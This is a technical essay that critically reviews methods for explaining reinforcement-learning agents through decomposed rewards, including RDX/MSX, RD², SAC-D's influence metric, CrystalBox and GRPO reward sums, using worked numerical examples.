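The public Gym file that defines the task, *lunar_lander.py*, computes a potential from the lander's state. The potential is minus 100 times the distance to the pad, minus 100 times the speed, minus 100 times the tilt, plus 10 for each leg on the ground, all in scaled units. The shaping reward at each step is the new potential minus the old one, with no discount factor. It is therefore potential-based in the sense of Ng and colleagues only for an agent with γ = 1, and Juozapaitis and colleagues used γ = 0.99.

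To see what is left over, split the undiscounted difference into two parts:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is proper shaping and drops out of the RDX. The rest doesn't, so the shaping entry is

$$\Delta_{\text{shaping}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}\Phi(s_k)\,\Big|\,a_1\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}\Phi(s_k)\,\Big|\,a_2\Big].$$

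(The final step of an episode gives a reward of +100 or −100 instead of the shaping reward, and the formula holds if the last potential before that step continues indefinitely.) The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$ add up to 1, so each sum is a weighted average of future potentials. At γ = 0.99 the average extends about 100 steps ahead, which is two seconds at the simulator's 50 frames per second. A positive entry therefore means the chosen action leads to states closer to the pad, slower or more upright over the next few seconds.

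This incentive is sizable. At the lander's starting height, the distance part of the potential is about −141, so the agent loses about 1.4 points for each step there compared with being at the pad. It loses 0.3 for firing the main engine. The agent therefore has more reason to hurry than the landing bonus and fuel penalties alone would give it, and this could change which policy is optimal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping procedures to rewards that were not potential-based. The warning from Juozapaitis and colleagues is therefore plausible.

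However, their bars don't establish it. An RDX compares two actions assuming the agent follows its usual policy afterwards, and a competent lander can correct almost any single move. Suppose firing the engine now keeps the potential 5 points higher for the next 20 steps and makes no difference after that. The shaping entry is 5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 0.9. A crash 100 steps away is worth about −37, so the crash entry would exceed the shaping entry only if skipping this firing raised the probability of a crash by more than about 2.5 percentage points. An agent that is good at avoiding crashes will usually have a small crash entry, because a single action hardly changes its risk of crashing.

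Shaping and crash avoidance are also correlated. A slow, upright descent scores well on velocity and tilt and avoids a crash, so the crash component may favour the same action as the shaping, by a smaller margin. The MSX shows that the shaping was sufficient for the preference, but if the remaining components favoured the same action, the agent would have made the same choice without the shaping values, as with the robot's punctuality and speed.

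Juozapaitis and colleagues modified the simulator to separate its components, but they don't report whether they discounted the shaping. The public file is a later version than they could have used, though the same undiscounted lines also appear in plangym, a more recent package. They had no exact component values for Lunar Lander, so some of the bars could be errors whether or not the shaping was discounted. They also didn't report how often the best action under the shaping differed from the best action under the other components, which would show whether shaping was steering the agent away from the environment's own reward.

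### Credit for an input that nobody uses

Correlation causes a different problem when explaining how a model uses its inputs. The problem also applies to component values, since they are inputs to a greedy agent's choice, but it is easiest to see with an ordinary sensor. Suppose the robot slows down whenever its camera sees people in the yard. The yard also has a lamp that is on exactly when people are there, which is half the time. The robot ignores the lamp. How much credit should the lamp get when the robot slows down?

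Shapley values require a prediction for each subset of the inputs, and researchers disagree about how to fill in the ones that are missing. The conditional method averages over the values that the missing input takes when the known inputs are as observed. The marginal method averages over all its values, whatever the known inputs are. With people in the yard and the lamp on, the two methods give these probabilities of slowing down:

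| Known inputs | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Camera only | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the camera** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Shapley value of the lamp** | 1/4 | 0 |

The conditional method gives the lamp half the credit because anyone who sees the lamp can work out what the robot will do. The marginal method gives the lamp none. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this dispute with a function of two inputs that returns the first and ignores the second. They cite the argument that marginal values are better because an input the model doesn't use always gets zero. The counterargument is that the marginal method feeds the model impossible combinations, such as an empty yard with the lamp on. They mainly use the conditional method, though their framework allows either.

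In a road-sign example from Beechey and colleagues, one car follows the arrow on each sign and ignores the distance, while another can use either. They give the first car's distance input a Shapley value of zero, assuming that the car turns at random when it can't see the arrow. But their general definition fills in the missing arrow from the states that the car actually visits. If only the first junction's sign reads "10 miles", the distance reveals the junction and therefore the turn. As long as the car meets its two junctions equally often, the distance then gets a value of 0.25, the same as for the car that uses it.

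Both answers are reasonable, since one is about information and the other about mechanism. An observer can use the lamp to predict the robot, but unscrewing the bulb would not show an engineer what would change the robot's behaviour. The marginal method and decision-time ablation are better suited to asking whether a component value causes an action. A plain sum can handle impossible combinations of inputs because it is defined for any numbers, but a neural network's output on inputs unlike its training data may reveal little about how it normally works.

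### Forcing components apart

If correlated components mislead, one remedy is to choose a decomposition whose components overlap as little as possible. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule for doing so, mainly to speed up learning, in tasks where the agent receives only the total reward and has to discover the components. Its example is a grid with a treasure worth +2 and a wandering monster worth −2, where the obvious split has one component for each. But the total reward *r* can also be split into *r*/2 and *r*/2, into *r* and 0, or into *r* + *f* and −*f*, where *f* is any function of the agent's position. The last split uses the same freedom to move reward terms between components.

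Their rule is based on which parts of the state each component needs. For the monster reward, these are the positions of the agent and the monster. Among all the ways to split the reward into a given number of components, they choose the one whose components need the least information in total, provided no component needs only parts of the state that another also needs. This excludes all the bad splits above. In *r* + *f* and −*f*, for example, the second component needs only the agent's position, which the first also needs.

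However, the rule doesn't make the split unique. The monster and treasure rewards both depend on the agent's position, so one can add a function of that position to the first and subtract it from the second without changing what either component depends on. The rule doesn't distinguish between these splits, even though their RDXs differ.

In practice, RD² uses neural networks and replaces the rule with three training objectives. For each component, a network produces a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that lets through some features of the state and blocks others. The first objective trains the component rewards predicted from the masked states to add up to the real reward. The second keeps the masks small, and the third favors masks that let through features the others block.

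In the monster and treasure grid, the masks converged to the correct parts of the state even though the network was trained only on the total reward. The network could also distinguish a reward of 0 with no event from a reward of 0 where the agent found the treasure and hit the monster at the same time. In the four sample predictions that Lin, Yang and colleagues list, the total is wrong by at most 0.08 and the components by up to 0.16. The two component errors have opposite signs in every case, as expected when training constrains only the sum of the components.

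The split is less clean in Atari games. In Gopher, one RD² component follows the gopher and the other follows the ground. When the agent hit the gopher in two sample frames, the ground component accounted for 0.21 and 0.24 of the 0.8 reward, more than the 0.11 or 0.12 it predicted when the agent filled a hole. An explanation based on these components would attribute part of the reward for hitting gophers to the ground. RD² learned faster than two earlier algorithms, in curves averaged over three training runs, but this is no evidence that the components are the right ones.

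The causal state distillation of Lu and colleagues builds on RD² and aims at explanation. It also learns a mask for each component, with four objectives:

- The encoded state should not change when the researchers disturb features they regard as non-causal, such as the scoreboard.
- The masked states should contain enough information to predict the reward.
- Each mask should let through as little as possible.
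- Different masks should share as little information as possible.

One version, R-Mask, learns its masks by predicting rewards, and its value networks see the whole state. In the other, Q-Mask, each value network sees only its own masked state. To measure the effect of the last two objectives, Lu and colleagues trained "Lite" versions without them.

Fidelity is the share of decisions that stay the same when the agent sees the masked states instead of the full one. The separation objectives raised R-Mask's fidelity from 79.9% to 84.6% in Gopher but lowered it from 88.2% to 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man, where about a third of the agent's decisions changed once it saw only the separated features. Lu and colleagues point out that the Lite masks in Ms. Pac-Man were dense and nearly identical, and that masking nothing gives 100% fidelity. That is a fair defence of the objectives, but it leaves a choice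 between masks that are easy to read and masks that preserve the agent's decisions.

Ms. Pac-Man is harder because its rewards depend on each other. The player gets 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for a ghost, but can eat ghosts only after eating a pill. Lu and colleagues found that the masks for ghosts and pills often looked alike, and suggest that the dependence between rewards violates their assumption that rewards are additive. The rewards are still additive, but the method can't separate their causes because getting a pill is a step towards eating a ghost.

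A method can also impose a separation that the agent itself doesn't make. R-Mask's masks show which features predict each reward, but its value networks can use anything on the screen, so a clean mask around the gopher doesn't show that the gopher value depends only on the gopher. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found signs that an ordinary decomposed agent used the scoreboard, and their objective trains the encoder to ignore it. Training with this objective may produce a better agent, but it doesn't explain the earlier one.

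This objection doesn't apply to Q-Mask, since its value networks can't use what the masks block. But Q-Mask is a different agent, and sometimes a worse one. In Ms. Pac-Man, its masks let through almost nothing, and its return was 19.8, compared with 29.9 for the Lite version. It did better in the monster and treasure grid, where its masks were much closer to the truth than R-Mask's and its average return was almost the same (1.97 against 2). The two rewards in that grid don't depend on each other, whereas an agent in Ms. Pac-Man may head for a pill mainly because of the ghosts it can eat afterwards. That reason involves both components, and a method that succeeded in keeping them apart would hide it.

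## What if the policy does not consult the component values when it acts?

A greedy agent adds up its component values every time it acts, so deleting one of them can change the action. Many other agents act without using these values. Suppose the delivery robot has an actor network that maps the state to a route, and a separate critic that holds the component values. After training, an engineer could delete the whole critic and the robot would drive exactly as before. Ablating the speed, battery or safety value at decision time would therefore have no effect.

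The component values may still be relevant to the route. The actor learned from the critic, so the values may have shaped the policy during training even though it doesn't use them when it acts. How strongly they shaped it depends on the training algorithm.

### How SAC-D trains its actor

MacGlashan and colleagues describe how to add component values to an actor-critic algorithm. The designer gives the critic one output per reward component, updates each output with the algorithm's usual rule and that component's reward, and sums the outputs whenever the algorithm improves the actor. SAC-D applies this method to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as steering angles. SAC gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random, and SAC-D treats this bonus as another component, so a lander with nine reward components has ten component values.

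Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw past steps from a store of experience, each with its list of component rewards.
2. For the state that followed each step, sample an action from the current actor and add the randomness bonus to the list.
3. Look up that action in two critics. A single critic tends to overestimate, so keep the one with the lower composite value and take every component value from it.
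4. Move each component's estimate toward its own reward plus the discounted component value from step 3.
5. In each original state, sample an action from the actor and adjust the actor to favour actions with higher composite values, while still encouraging randomness.

The next action in step 2 comes from the actor, so the component values are forecasts of what the actor will earn. Influence runs the other way, from the values to the actor, only in step 5. There, component *c* pushes the actor's choice of action *u* in proportion to

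$$w_c\,\nabla_u Q_c(s,u),$$

where $w_c$ is the component's weight in the reward and the gradient $\nabla_u$ measures how fast the component value changes as the action changes. The pushes from all the components add up. A component with an enormous value that barely depends on the action hardly moves the actor, just as only differences between actions matter to a greedy agent. (The influence measure that MacGlashan and colleagues propose is built from these slopes.)

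MacGlashan and colleagues tested what happens when the weight of one component changes during training. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, and a robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it makes progress. Early in training, agents tended to settle into standing still. The researchers started the weight of the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 over the course of training. Over the first 200,000 updates, these agents made much more forward progress than agents with a constant weight. The component values don't depend on the weights, so the change worked through the weighted sum that trains the actor. This is good evidence that the penalty had been holding the agents back during training, but changing the weight after training would have had no effect on the policy.

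Decomposing the critic can also change the agent it is supposed to explain. Suppose one critic gives an action component values of (5, 3) and the other gives (2, 7), for totals of 8 and 9. SAC-D uses 5 and 3, from the critic with the lower total. Taking the lower value for each component separately would give (2, 3), whose total of 5 is below either critic's prediction. A version that did this performed worse than ordinary SAC across eight benchmark tasks. To match SAC, MacGlashan and colleagues needed the fix in step 3 and a further method for reconciling the components' conflicting gradients. Their best version slightly outscored SAC overall. But actors with equal scores can still differ, so SAC-D's component values describe the SAC-D actor, not the one that plain SAC would have produced.

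### When the actor and the critic disagree

The final actor results from many small updates, each based on an earlier version of the critic, but an RDX uses only the last version. The RDX is a good guide to the actor if the actor has fully adapted to that version. In SAC, a fully adapted actor would be a Boltzmann policy over the composite values, because that policy best satisfies the actor's training objective. Such an actor behaves as if it added up the component values, although it doesn't compute that sum.

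A real actor can fall short of this. Suppose that late in training, after some near misses in the yard, the critic lowers the safety value of the short route from −5 to −9. The composite values are now 8 for the short route and 9 for the long one. The actor still favors the short route because its policy takes many updates to change, and then training stops. The robot keeps taking the short route, with an RDX of +5 for speed, +2 for battery and −8 for safety. These entries sum to −1, so the robot takes the worse route by the critic's estimates. No MSX exists, because the advantages total only 7 and can't outweigh the safety disadvantage of 8.

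A greedy agent always takes the action it values most, but an actor trained with a separate critic may not. Anyone who wants to explain an actor with its critic's values can easily check for this by counting how often the critic gives some other action a higher value. Comparing predicted with collected returns does not replace this check, because a critic can perfectly predict the return of the short route that the actor takes and still give the long route a higher value.

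Passing the check is necessary for the explanation to be faithful, but it isn't sufficient, because an actor and a critic can agree while relying on different features of the state. The critic's safety value might depend on the people in the yard, while the actor has learned to react to the lamp. If the bulb failed while people were in the yard, the critic would give driving into it a low safety value, but the actor would still drive in.

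### Learning from sampled returns

MacGlashan and colleagues list as a limitation that component values are less closely linked to decisions when a method improves the policy with "empirical returns", the returns the agent actually collected. The simplest such method shows how weak the link can be. The robot picks a route at random according to its policy, collects a return, and makes that route more likely in proportion to the return minus a baseline. The critic only supplies the baseline, which is its estimate for the state and is the same whichever route the robot takes.

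Suppose the robot currently takes each route half the time and earns a return of 12 on the short route and 9 on the long one. The push on the log-odds of the short route is the return minus the baseline, multiplied by +½ after a short trip and −½ after a long one.

| Baseline | Push after a short trip | Push after a long trip | Average push toward the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | −4.5 | +0.75 |
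| 10 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 100 | −44 | +45.5 | +0.75 |

The average update is the same for every baseline. A sensible baseline makes learning less noisy and an absurd one can make it noisy enough to fail, but neither favours a route. If the critic split its estimate into speed, battery and safety, the designer could double the safety part without systematically making the robot drive more safely. Such a critic also has no separate values for the two routes, so it can't produce an RDX.

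The reward components still matter. The average push of 0.75 splits into +1.25 from speed, +0.5 from battery and −1 from safety, which is the original RDX divided by four. But these numbers come from the rewards the robot collected on its trips, not from the critic's predictions. So it can be true that the policy came about "because of speed" even when the critic's speed value had no part in it. Many practical algorithms fall between this case and SAC-D. They use real rewards for some number of steps and the critic's estimate for the rest, so the critic's errors affect the direction of learning to a degree that depends on the number of steps.

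### Forecasts for a finished policy

An operator with a working controller may not want to retrain it. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) addresses this case for controllers in computer networks. One controller chooses the quality of each chunk of a streamed video, and its reward combines picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. Another sets how fast a sender transmits data, with a reward for throughput and penalties for delay and loss.

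They run the finished controller in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions, and measure the discounted return for each component. Some runs begin with an action the controller would not necessarily have chosen before the controller takes over, so the data also cover rejected actions. A separate network then learns by ordinary regression to predict the component returns from the state and the action. Because this training doesn't use bootstrapping, errors can't compound as they did in Lunar Lander. On recordings held back from training, the network's predictions were closer to the measured returns than those of two alternatives that simulated a sample of possible futures, both for the actions the controller took and for others.

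Patel and colleagues call this closeness "fidelity". The word normally describes how well a simple model imitates the complex one it is meant to explain. Here it describes how well the predictor matches the controller's true return, regardless of how the controller chooses actions, so they tested whether the component values are accurate. They point out that their method works for any fixed policy, including a random one, and leaves the controller unchanged. These are advantages for an operator, but they also mean that the predictor has no causal role in the controller's decisions, and deleting it would not change any action.

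*TalkToAgent* needs no trained predictor because it assumes a simulator is available when the user asks a question. Its test case is a system of four connected water tanks in which an actor trained with SAC runs two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. To explain an action, *TalkToAgent* runs the actor forward in the simulator and adds up the reward by component and time step, without using the critic that trained the actor. The evaluation covered whether the language model sent 90 sample questions to the right tool (97.5% for the best version), whether it wrote working code for alternative policies, and whether a few example explanations made sense.

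In one of these examples, the explanation was that the agent first concentrated on one tank's level and later on both. The simulation shows only the order in which the errors shrank. The tanks are coupled, so correcting one level disturbs the other, and this coupling might produce the same order even if the policy had no such priority.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* has the most stringent test of accuracy among these methods. It uses a small taxi game with limited fuel and random traffic jams, for which exact answers can be computed. After training a near-optimal policy, the researchers trained a predictor for each of six events, such as picking up the passenger or running out of fuel, to give the probability of the event at each future step. The average squared errors were below 0.001, but the worst errors were much larger, up to 0.28 for actions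 the policy chose and up to 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. A probability that is wrong by 0.78 is useless, and contrastive explanations depend on the predictions for rejected actions, so a low average gives little assurance about the explanation of a particular decision.

The taxi also shows what a forecast can add. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast shows the taxi collecting the passenger and driving straight to the destination. With 9 units and everything else the same, it shows the taxi refuelling first. The forecasts describe the two plans, but it is fair to conclude that the fuel level made the difference because changing only that level changed the policy's plan.

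### Can a forecast be evidence about reasons?

Patel and colleagues justify their approach on the grounds that a controller selects actions to maximise future returns. If that were strictly true, an accurate forecast of those returns would come close to an explanation, because training would have favoured an action for the returns that make it best, even if the controller never computes them. The argument weakens as the policy gets worse, and operators most want an explanation when the controller is faulty.

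They do offer some evidence that a forecast can point to the right part of the reward. Their video controller sometimes lowered the picture quality when conditions looked good. They compared the forecasts for lowering the quality and for keeping it, and recorded which component differed most. With a weight of 100 on stalling, that component was usually stalling. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often in such states, and stalling was less often the dominant component. We would expect this if the stalling penalty had been the cause. But this is a single scenario, and their rule picks the component with the largest absolute difference, which may count against the action taken. When the yard was busier, the delivery robot's RDX was +5, +2 and −6, so this rule would have picked safety as the reason for driving through the yard, even though safety counted against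 it.

Patel and colleagues tried to bring the forecast closer to the policy in the data-transmission controller by training them together. Giving the predictor's errors more weight made the controller worse without improving the predictor, and giving them less weight nearly restored the controller's performance but made the predictor worse. They suggest that the predictor had to learn to predict returns that kept changing as the policy changed.

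In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) go further and replace the agent. They split the Q-value by time, into the expected reward at each of the next *N* steps plus a remainder. In their example, a drone can fly up to a chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The Q-values are close, 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, but the first comes from a single reward at the end and the second from a series of smaller rewards.

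They start from trained Atari agents and train a student for each, first on the original agent's stored experience and then in the game. The student learns the separate entries and acts greedily on their sum, so the entries affect its choices just as component values would. In one configuration, the students slightly outscored the original agents in all three games, for example by 399 to 387 in Breakout.

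Using the student to explain the teacher is a problem. Towers and colleagues checked that the student's Q-values were close to the teacher's, but close Q-values don't guarantee the same choice where action gaps are small. There is no good basis for assuming that the student's reasons were the teacher's without at least counting how often the two choose the same action.

### What a trained Q-function has already lost

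Training a student or running the policy again can provide information about the expected future that cannot, in general, be recovered from the Q-values the agent already has. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves this limit. In its example, one action from the start state leads to an upper state and the other to a lower state. From either state, the best next move earns 2 and the other earns 1. With no discounting, both first actions have a Q-value of 2. The start state has the same value whether the agent breaks the tie by going up or down, so nobody can work out from that value which states the agent will visit.

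The same reasoning applies to reward components. A total of 10 could be 10 points of speed, 10 of safety or any mixture of the two, so the components can't be recovered from the sum. Towers and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their student only on the sum of its entries, and the separate entries did not converge to the right values.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no after-the-fact method can produce explanations of this kind, but the example proves only that the future can't be recovered from values alone. Running the finished policy will show whether it goes up or down. But Yau and colleagues want to recover the futures that went into the Q-values during training, and a new run may not reveal those.

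They propose to record them as training goes on. Next to each Q-value, the agent keeps a "belief map" **H**, which holds the discounted number of times it expects to visit each state and action afterwards. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map with the same learning rate and the same next action:

$$\mathbf H(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf H(s,a)+\alpha\big[\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma\,\mathbf H(s',a^{+})\big].$$

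Here $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ counts the present visit and $a^{+}$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the map by the reward for each state and action gives exactly the Q-value at every stage of training. This follows by induction, because the two quantities start equal and each update changes them in the same way. The proof fails for neural networks, which start from random weights, although Yau and colleagues report that their method still gave useful maps for them.

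So multiplying the map by one component's rewards would give that component's value. The components' values would add up to the Q-value the agent acts on, even if a designer thought of the components only after training.

Their blackjack example shows that a fresh forecast can miss the reason for an agent's action. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past hands. The second agent was too cautious and stopped drawing cards early. Compared with simulations of the game, its belief map overestimated the chance of going bust after drawing. A CrystalBox for this agent would accurately predict what happens after drawing another card, but it would not explain the agent's caution. The belief map explains it better, despite being a worse forecast, because it shows the inflated risk behind the agent's Q-values.

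### Language models trained on a summed reward

Developers also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models, often with a reward that is a sum of automatic checks. One term may reward an answer in the required format, another a correct answer, and a third a command that runs when the model sends it to an outside tool. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic at all. For each prompt it samples a group of *G* responses from the model, scores each one, and computes its advantage

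$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

There are no Q-values here to decompose, but the scores can still be split by check. If the total is $\sum_k w_kR_k$, the advantage is exactly the sum of the terms $w_k(R_{k,i}-\bar R_k)/\sigma_R$. A developer can use these terms to see how much each check contributed to one response's push in one update, but this does not establish that the model behaves as it does because of, say, the accuracy reward.

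Correlation between rewards again makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose two of the four responses in a group are well formatted and correct, and the other two are neither. With both rewards at equal weight, the scores are 2, 2, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Either reward alone gives the same advantages, so the developer could delete the other without changing the update. If the four responses instead cover every combination of format and accuracy, the two rewards have zero covariance within the group. Deleting the accuracy reward then raises the advantage of the well-formatted wrong answer from 0 to +1, so the effects of the two rewards can be distinguished.

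Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, a preprint on models that handle both images and text, state a theorem about how much such covariances matter. They compare GRPO on the summed reward with a version that computes a separately normalised advantage for each component and then adds up the objectives. The theorem assumes that

- the training objective is smooth, so its gradient doesn't change abruptly as the model's weights change;
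- the gradient estimates are right on average, with a variance that grows with the number of components *K* and shrinks with the group size;
- the number of nested tool calls has a fixed limit;
- each component's score lies between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, the claim is that separate treatment loses at most

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2G}\sum_{k<k'}w_kw_{k'}\,\big|\mathrm{Cov}(R_k,R_{k'})\big|+\frac{K-1}{G}\,\sigma^2_{\text{norm}}$$

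of the joint objective. The last term, $\sigma^2_{\text{norm}}$, measures how far a response's advantage under a single component can differ from its advantage under the sum.

The division by *G* looks doubtful. Suppose a model gives only two kinds of response to a prompt. Kind A scores 1 on the first component and 0 on the second, and kind B scores 0 and 0.5. A has the higher summed reward, so GRPO favours it. When each component is normalised separately, the first favours A and the second favours B by exactly the same amount, whatever the group size, so they cancel and the model learns nothing. The loss stays the same as *G* grows while the bound shrinks toward zero, so the theorem seems to need a further condition.

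The supporting experiments are also hard to rely on. Adams and colleagues measure agreement between components with an "alignment" score, the weighted covariances divided by the variance of the total reward, and report values up to 0.9. With two components this score can't exceed 0.25, because the variance of the total is always at least four times the weighted covariance. They also say that treating components separately works well when the components are positively correlated, but the first term of their bound grows with any correlation, positive or negative.

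Even a corrected theorem of this kind would not answer the developer's question, because it only bounds the difference in the objective between two ways of training on all the components. It doesn't cover training with a component removed, and two models with nearly the same objective value can behave differently. Low covariance makes it easier to credit one reward term with a behaviour, since the terms then influence different responses. But the covariance depends on the responses the model currently produces, so it changes during training.

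The format reward, for example, strongly affects the model's updates early on, when some responses in each group are badly formatted. Once every response in a group is well formatted, they all get the same format score, so the format reward no longer affects their advantages. A developer who looked only at the last updates would conclude that the format reward had no influence, even though the model may have learned its formatting from it.

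## How can a component's influence be tested by intervention?

A component can stop affecting the updates once the agent has learned from it, as the format reward does, so a record of late training is a poor guide to what shaped a policy. A more direct approach is to change a component and see whether the agent acts differently. MacGlashan and colleagues based their influence metric on this idea. They intend low influence to mean that removing a component would not change the agent's decisions, and high influence to mean that removing it would change them significantly.

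They designed the influence metric for continuous actions, such as running an engine at any strength. An RDX compares an action with an alternative, and there is no obvious alternative when a lander can choose among infinitely many engine settings. They say that the RDX and MSX could be adapted to continuous actions, but that influence is easier to use in that setting and to summarise over many states.

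### Three versions of the metric

MacGlashan and colleagues start from an ideal definition and simplify it twice. The ideal, optimal influence, is the distance between two actions in the same state *s*. One is the action of the best policy for the full reward, and the other is the action of the best policy for the reward without component *i*:

$$\mathcal I_i^{*}(s)=\big\lVert \pi^{*}(s)-\pi^{*}_{\neg i}(s)\big\rVert_2.$$

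Computing it means solving the whole task again for every component. The first simplification, one-step influence for short, keeps the current policy's component values and compares the actions with the highest sum, with and without component *i*:

$$\big\lVert a^{+}-a^{+}_{\neg i}\big\rVert_2.$$

Here $a^{+}$ is the action with the highest composite value, and $a^{+}_{\neg i}$ is the action with the highest value of $Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}=\sum_{j\neq i}w_jQ^{\pi}_j$, the sum without component *i*.

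Finding the best of infinitely many actions is slow, and the answer is sensitive to noise in the learned values. The second simplification therefore replaces the search with a small step uphill. It starts from the actor's preferred action $\bar a$ and moves in the direction in which the composite value rises fastest, then does the same without component *i*. The distance between the two end points is the gradient influence:

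$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{a}Q^{\pi}(s,\bar a)-\nabla_{a}Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\big\rVert_2,$$

where λ is the step size. This is the version they use in practice. To compare components, they usually divide each one's influence by the total for all components, which gives its fractional influence.

Each version answers a different question about causes.

| Version | Question it answers |
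|---|---|
| Optimal influence | Would the best policy act differently if the reward had never included this component? |
| One-step influence | Would a greedy agent act differently if this component value disappeared from its sum now? |
| Gradient influence | How hard does this component value push the actor at the present moment in training? |

Optimal influence is retraining ablation under the assumption that training always finds the best policy. One-step influence is decision-time ablation for continuous actions. In the earlier example with two decisions, deleting component 2 switched the agent from L to R, but retraining without it did not. By these definitions, component 2 would have one-step influence but no optimal influence. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that component values describe what to expect under the learned policy, and that changing the weights does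 not reveal what to expect once a policy has adapted to the new weights.

### What gradient influence leaves out

The formula for gradient influence simplifies in a way that the paper does not mention. The composite value is $Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}+w_iQ^{\pi}_i$, so when one gradient is subtracted from the other, everything except component *i* cancels:

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\lVert\nabla_{a}Q^{\pi}_i(s,\bar a)\big\rVert_2.$$

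Gradient influence is proportional to the length of the component's own action gradient. The other components affect it only by helping to determine the action $\bar a$.

For two neighbouring actions, each entry of the RDX is approximately the component's slope times the distance between the actions. Gradient influence is therefore an RDX against the immediate neighbours with the signs removed, so a component that is higher for a neighbouring action counts as much as one that is higher for the chosen action.

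At a peak of the composite value, its gradient is zero, so the components' weighted gradients sum to zero. With two components, these gradients are equal and opposite, so each component has a fractional influence of one half, unless both gradients are zero. With more than two, no component's influence can exceed one half, because the other components' gradients must cancel its own.

For example, suppose the delivery robot chooses a driving speed *a*, where 0 is its normal speed. The speed component has the value $-(a-1)^2$, which is highest at 1, and the safety component has the value $-9(a+1)^2$, which is highest at −1. Their sum is highest at −0.8.

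| Component | Slope at −0.8 | Fractional influence | Best speed if deleted | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +3.6 | 1/2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Safety | −3.6 | 1/2 | +1 | 1.8 |

Deleting safety changes the robot's driving nine times as much as deleting speed does, although the two have the same gradient influence. The change equals the slope, 3.6 in both cases, divided by the curvature of the remaining values. That curvature is 18 without speed, which gives a change of 0.2, and 2 without safety, which gives 1.8. Dividing gradient influence by the curvature would fix the metric here, but not for the agents that MacGlashan and colleagues trained. Their critics use ReLU units, which make the values piecewise linear in the action, so the curvature is zero almost everywhere. For those agents it would be better to search a large sample of actions for the best one.

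Gradient influence also can't reveal redundancy, which is the problem with the robot's punctuality and speed rewards. Suppose speed and punctuality each have the value $-2(a-1)^2$ and safety has $-(a+1)^2$. The robot then drives at 0.6.

| Deleted | Best speed | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone, or punctuality alone | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Speed and punctuality together | −1 | 1.6 |
| Safety | 1 | 0.4 |

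Removing speed and punctuality together changes the robot's driving four times as much as removing safety, even though safety has a fractional influence of 1/2 and the other two have only 1/4 each. The joint change of 1.6 is far larger than the sum of the two single changes, 0.53, which indicates that speed and punctuality are redundant. No calculation with gradients at the chosen action could reveal this, because slopes that point the same way add up.

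A component can decide the action even when its gradient influence is zero. Suppose the robot can steer through either of two gaps. The progress value peaks at 1 in the left gap and at 2 in the right, while the safety value is 0 throughout the left gap and −5 throughout the right. The robot steers to the left peak, where both values are flat, so safety has no gradient influence. Without safety, though, the robot would steer right. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it depends only on values near the chosen action.

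MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the metric with a drawing of three components over a two-dimensional action. Component 3 is large but nearly uniform, and they correctly give it low influence. They say component 1 has low influence because component 2 outweighs it. The formula can't support that explanation, since component 1's influence is calculated without component 2. If the action were exactly at the peak and component 3 were exactly flat, components 1 and 2 would have the same influence. Any difference between them comes from the action being slightly off the peak.

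### Influence in Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues tracked fractional influence throughout training, averaged over ten runs. The landing reward had little influence at first. The crash penalty had a lot of influence early on and less later, which they take as a sign that agents first learn to avoid crashing. The shaping components for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence, which they think may point to over-reliance on shaping rewards. Several other components never had much influence, and might be unnecessary or need more attention.

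The shaping result agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded from their bars, but both depend on how the simulator computes shaping. MacGlashan and colleagues exposed the simulator's reward terms unchanged and trained with γ = 0.99, so their agents probably had the same undiscounted shaping as the public file. If so, the influence they measured combines a real incentive to hurry with any errors the critic made.

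Low crash influence late in training is ambiguous too. A lander that descends safely may be taking an action where small changes to the engines barely affect the chance of a crash, as with the robot in the left gap. The crash penalty could still be keeping it from a very different manoeuvre. For the same reason, deleting components that never had much influence would be risky before trying a run without them.

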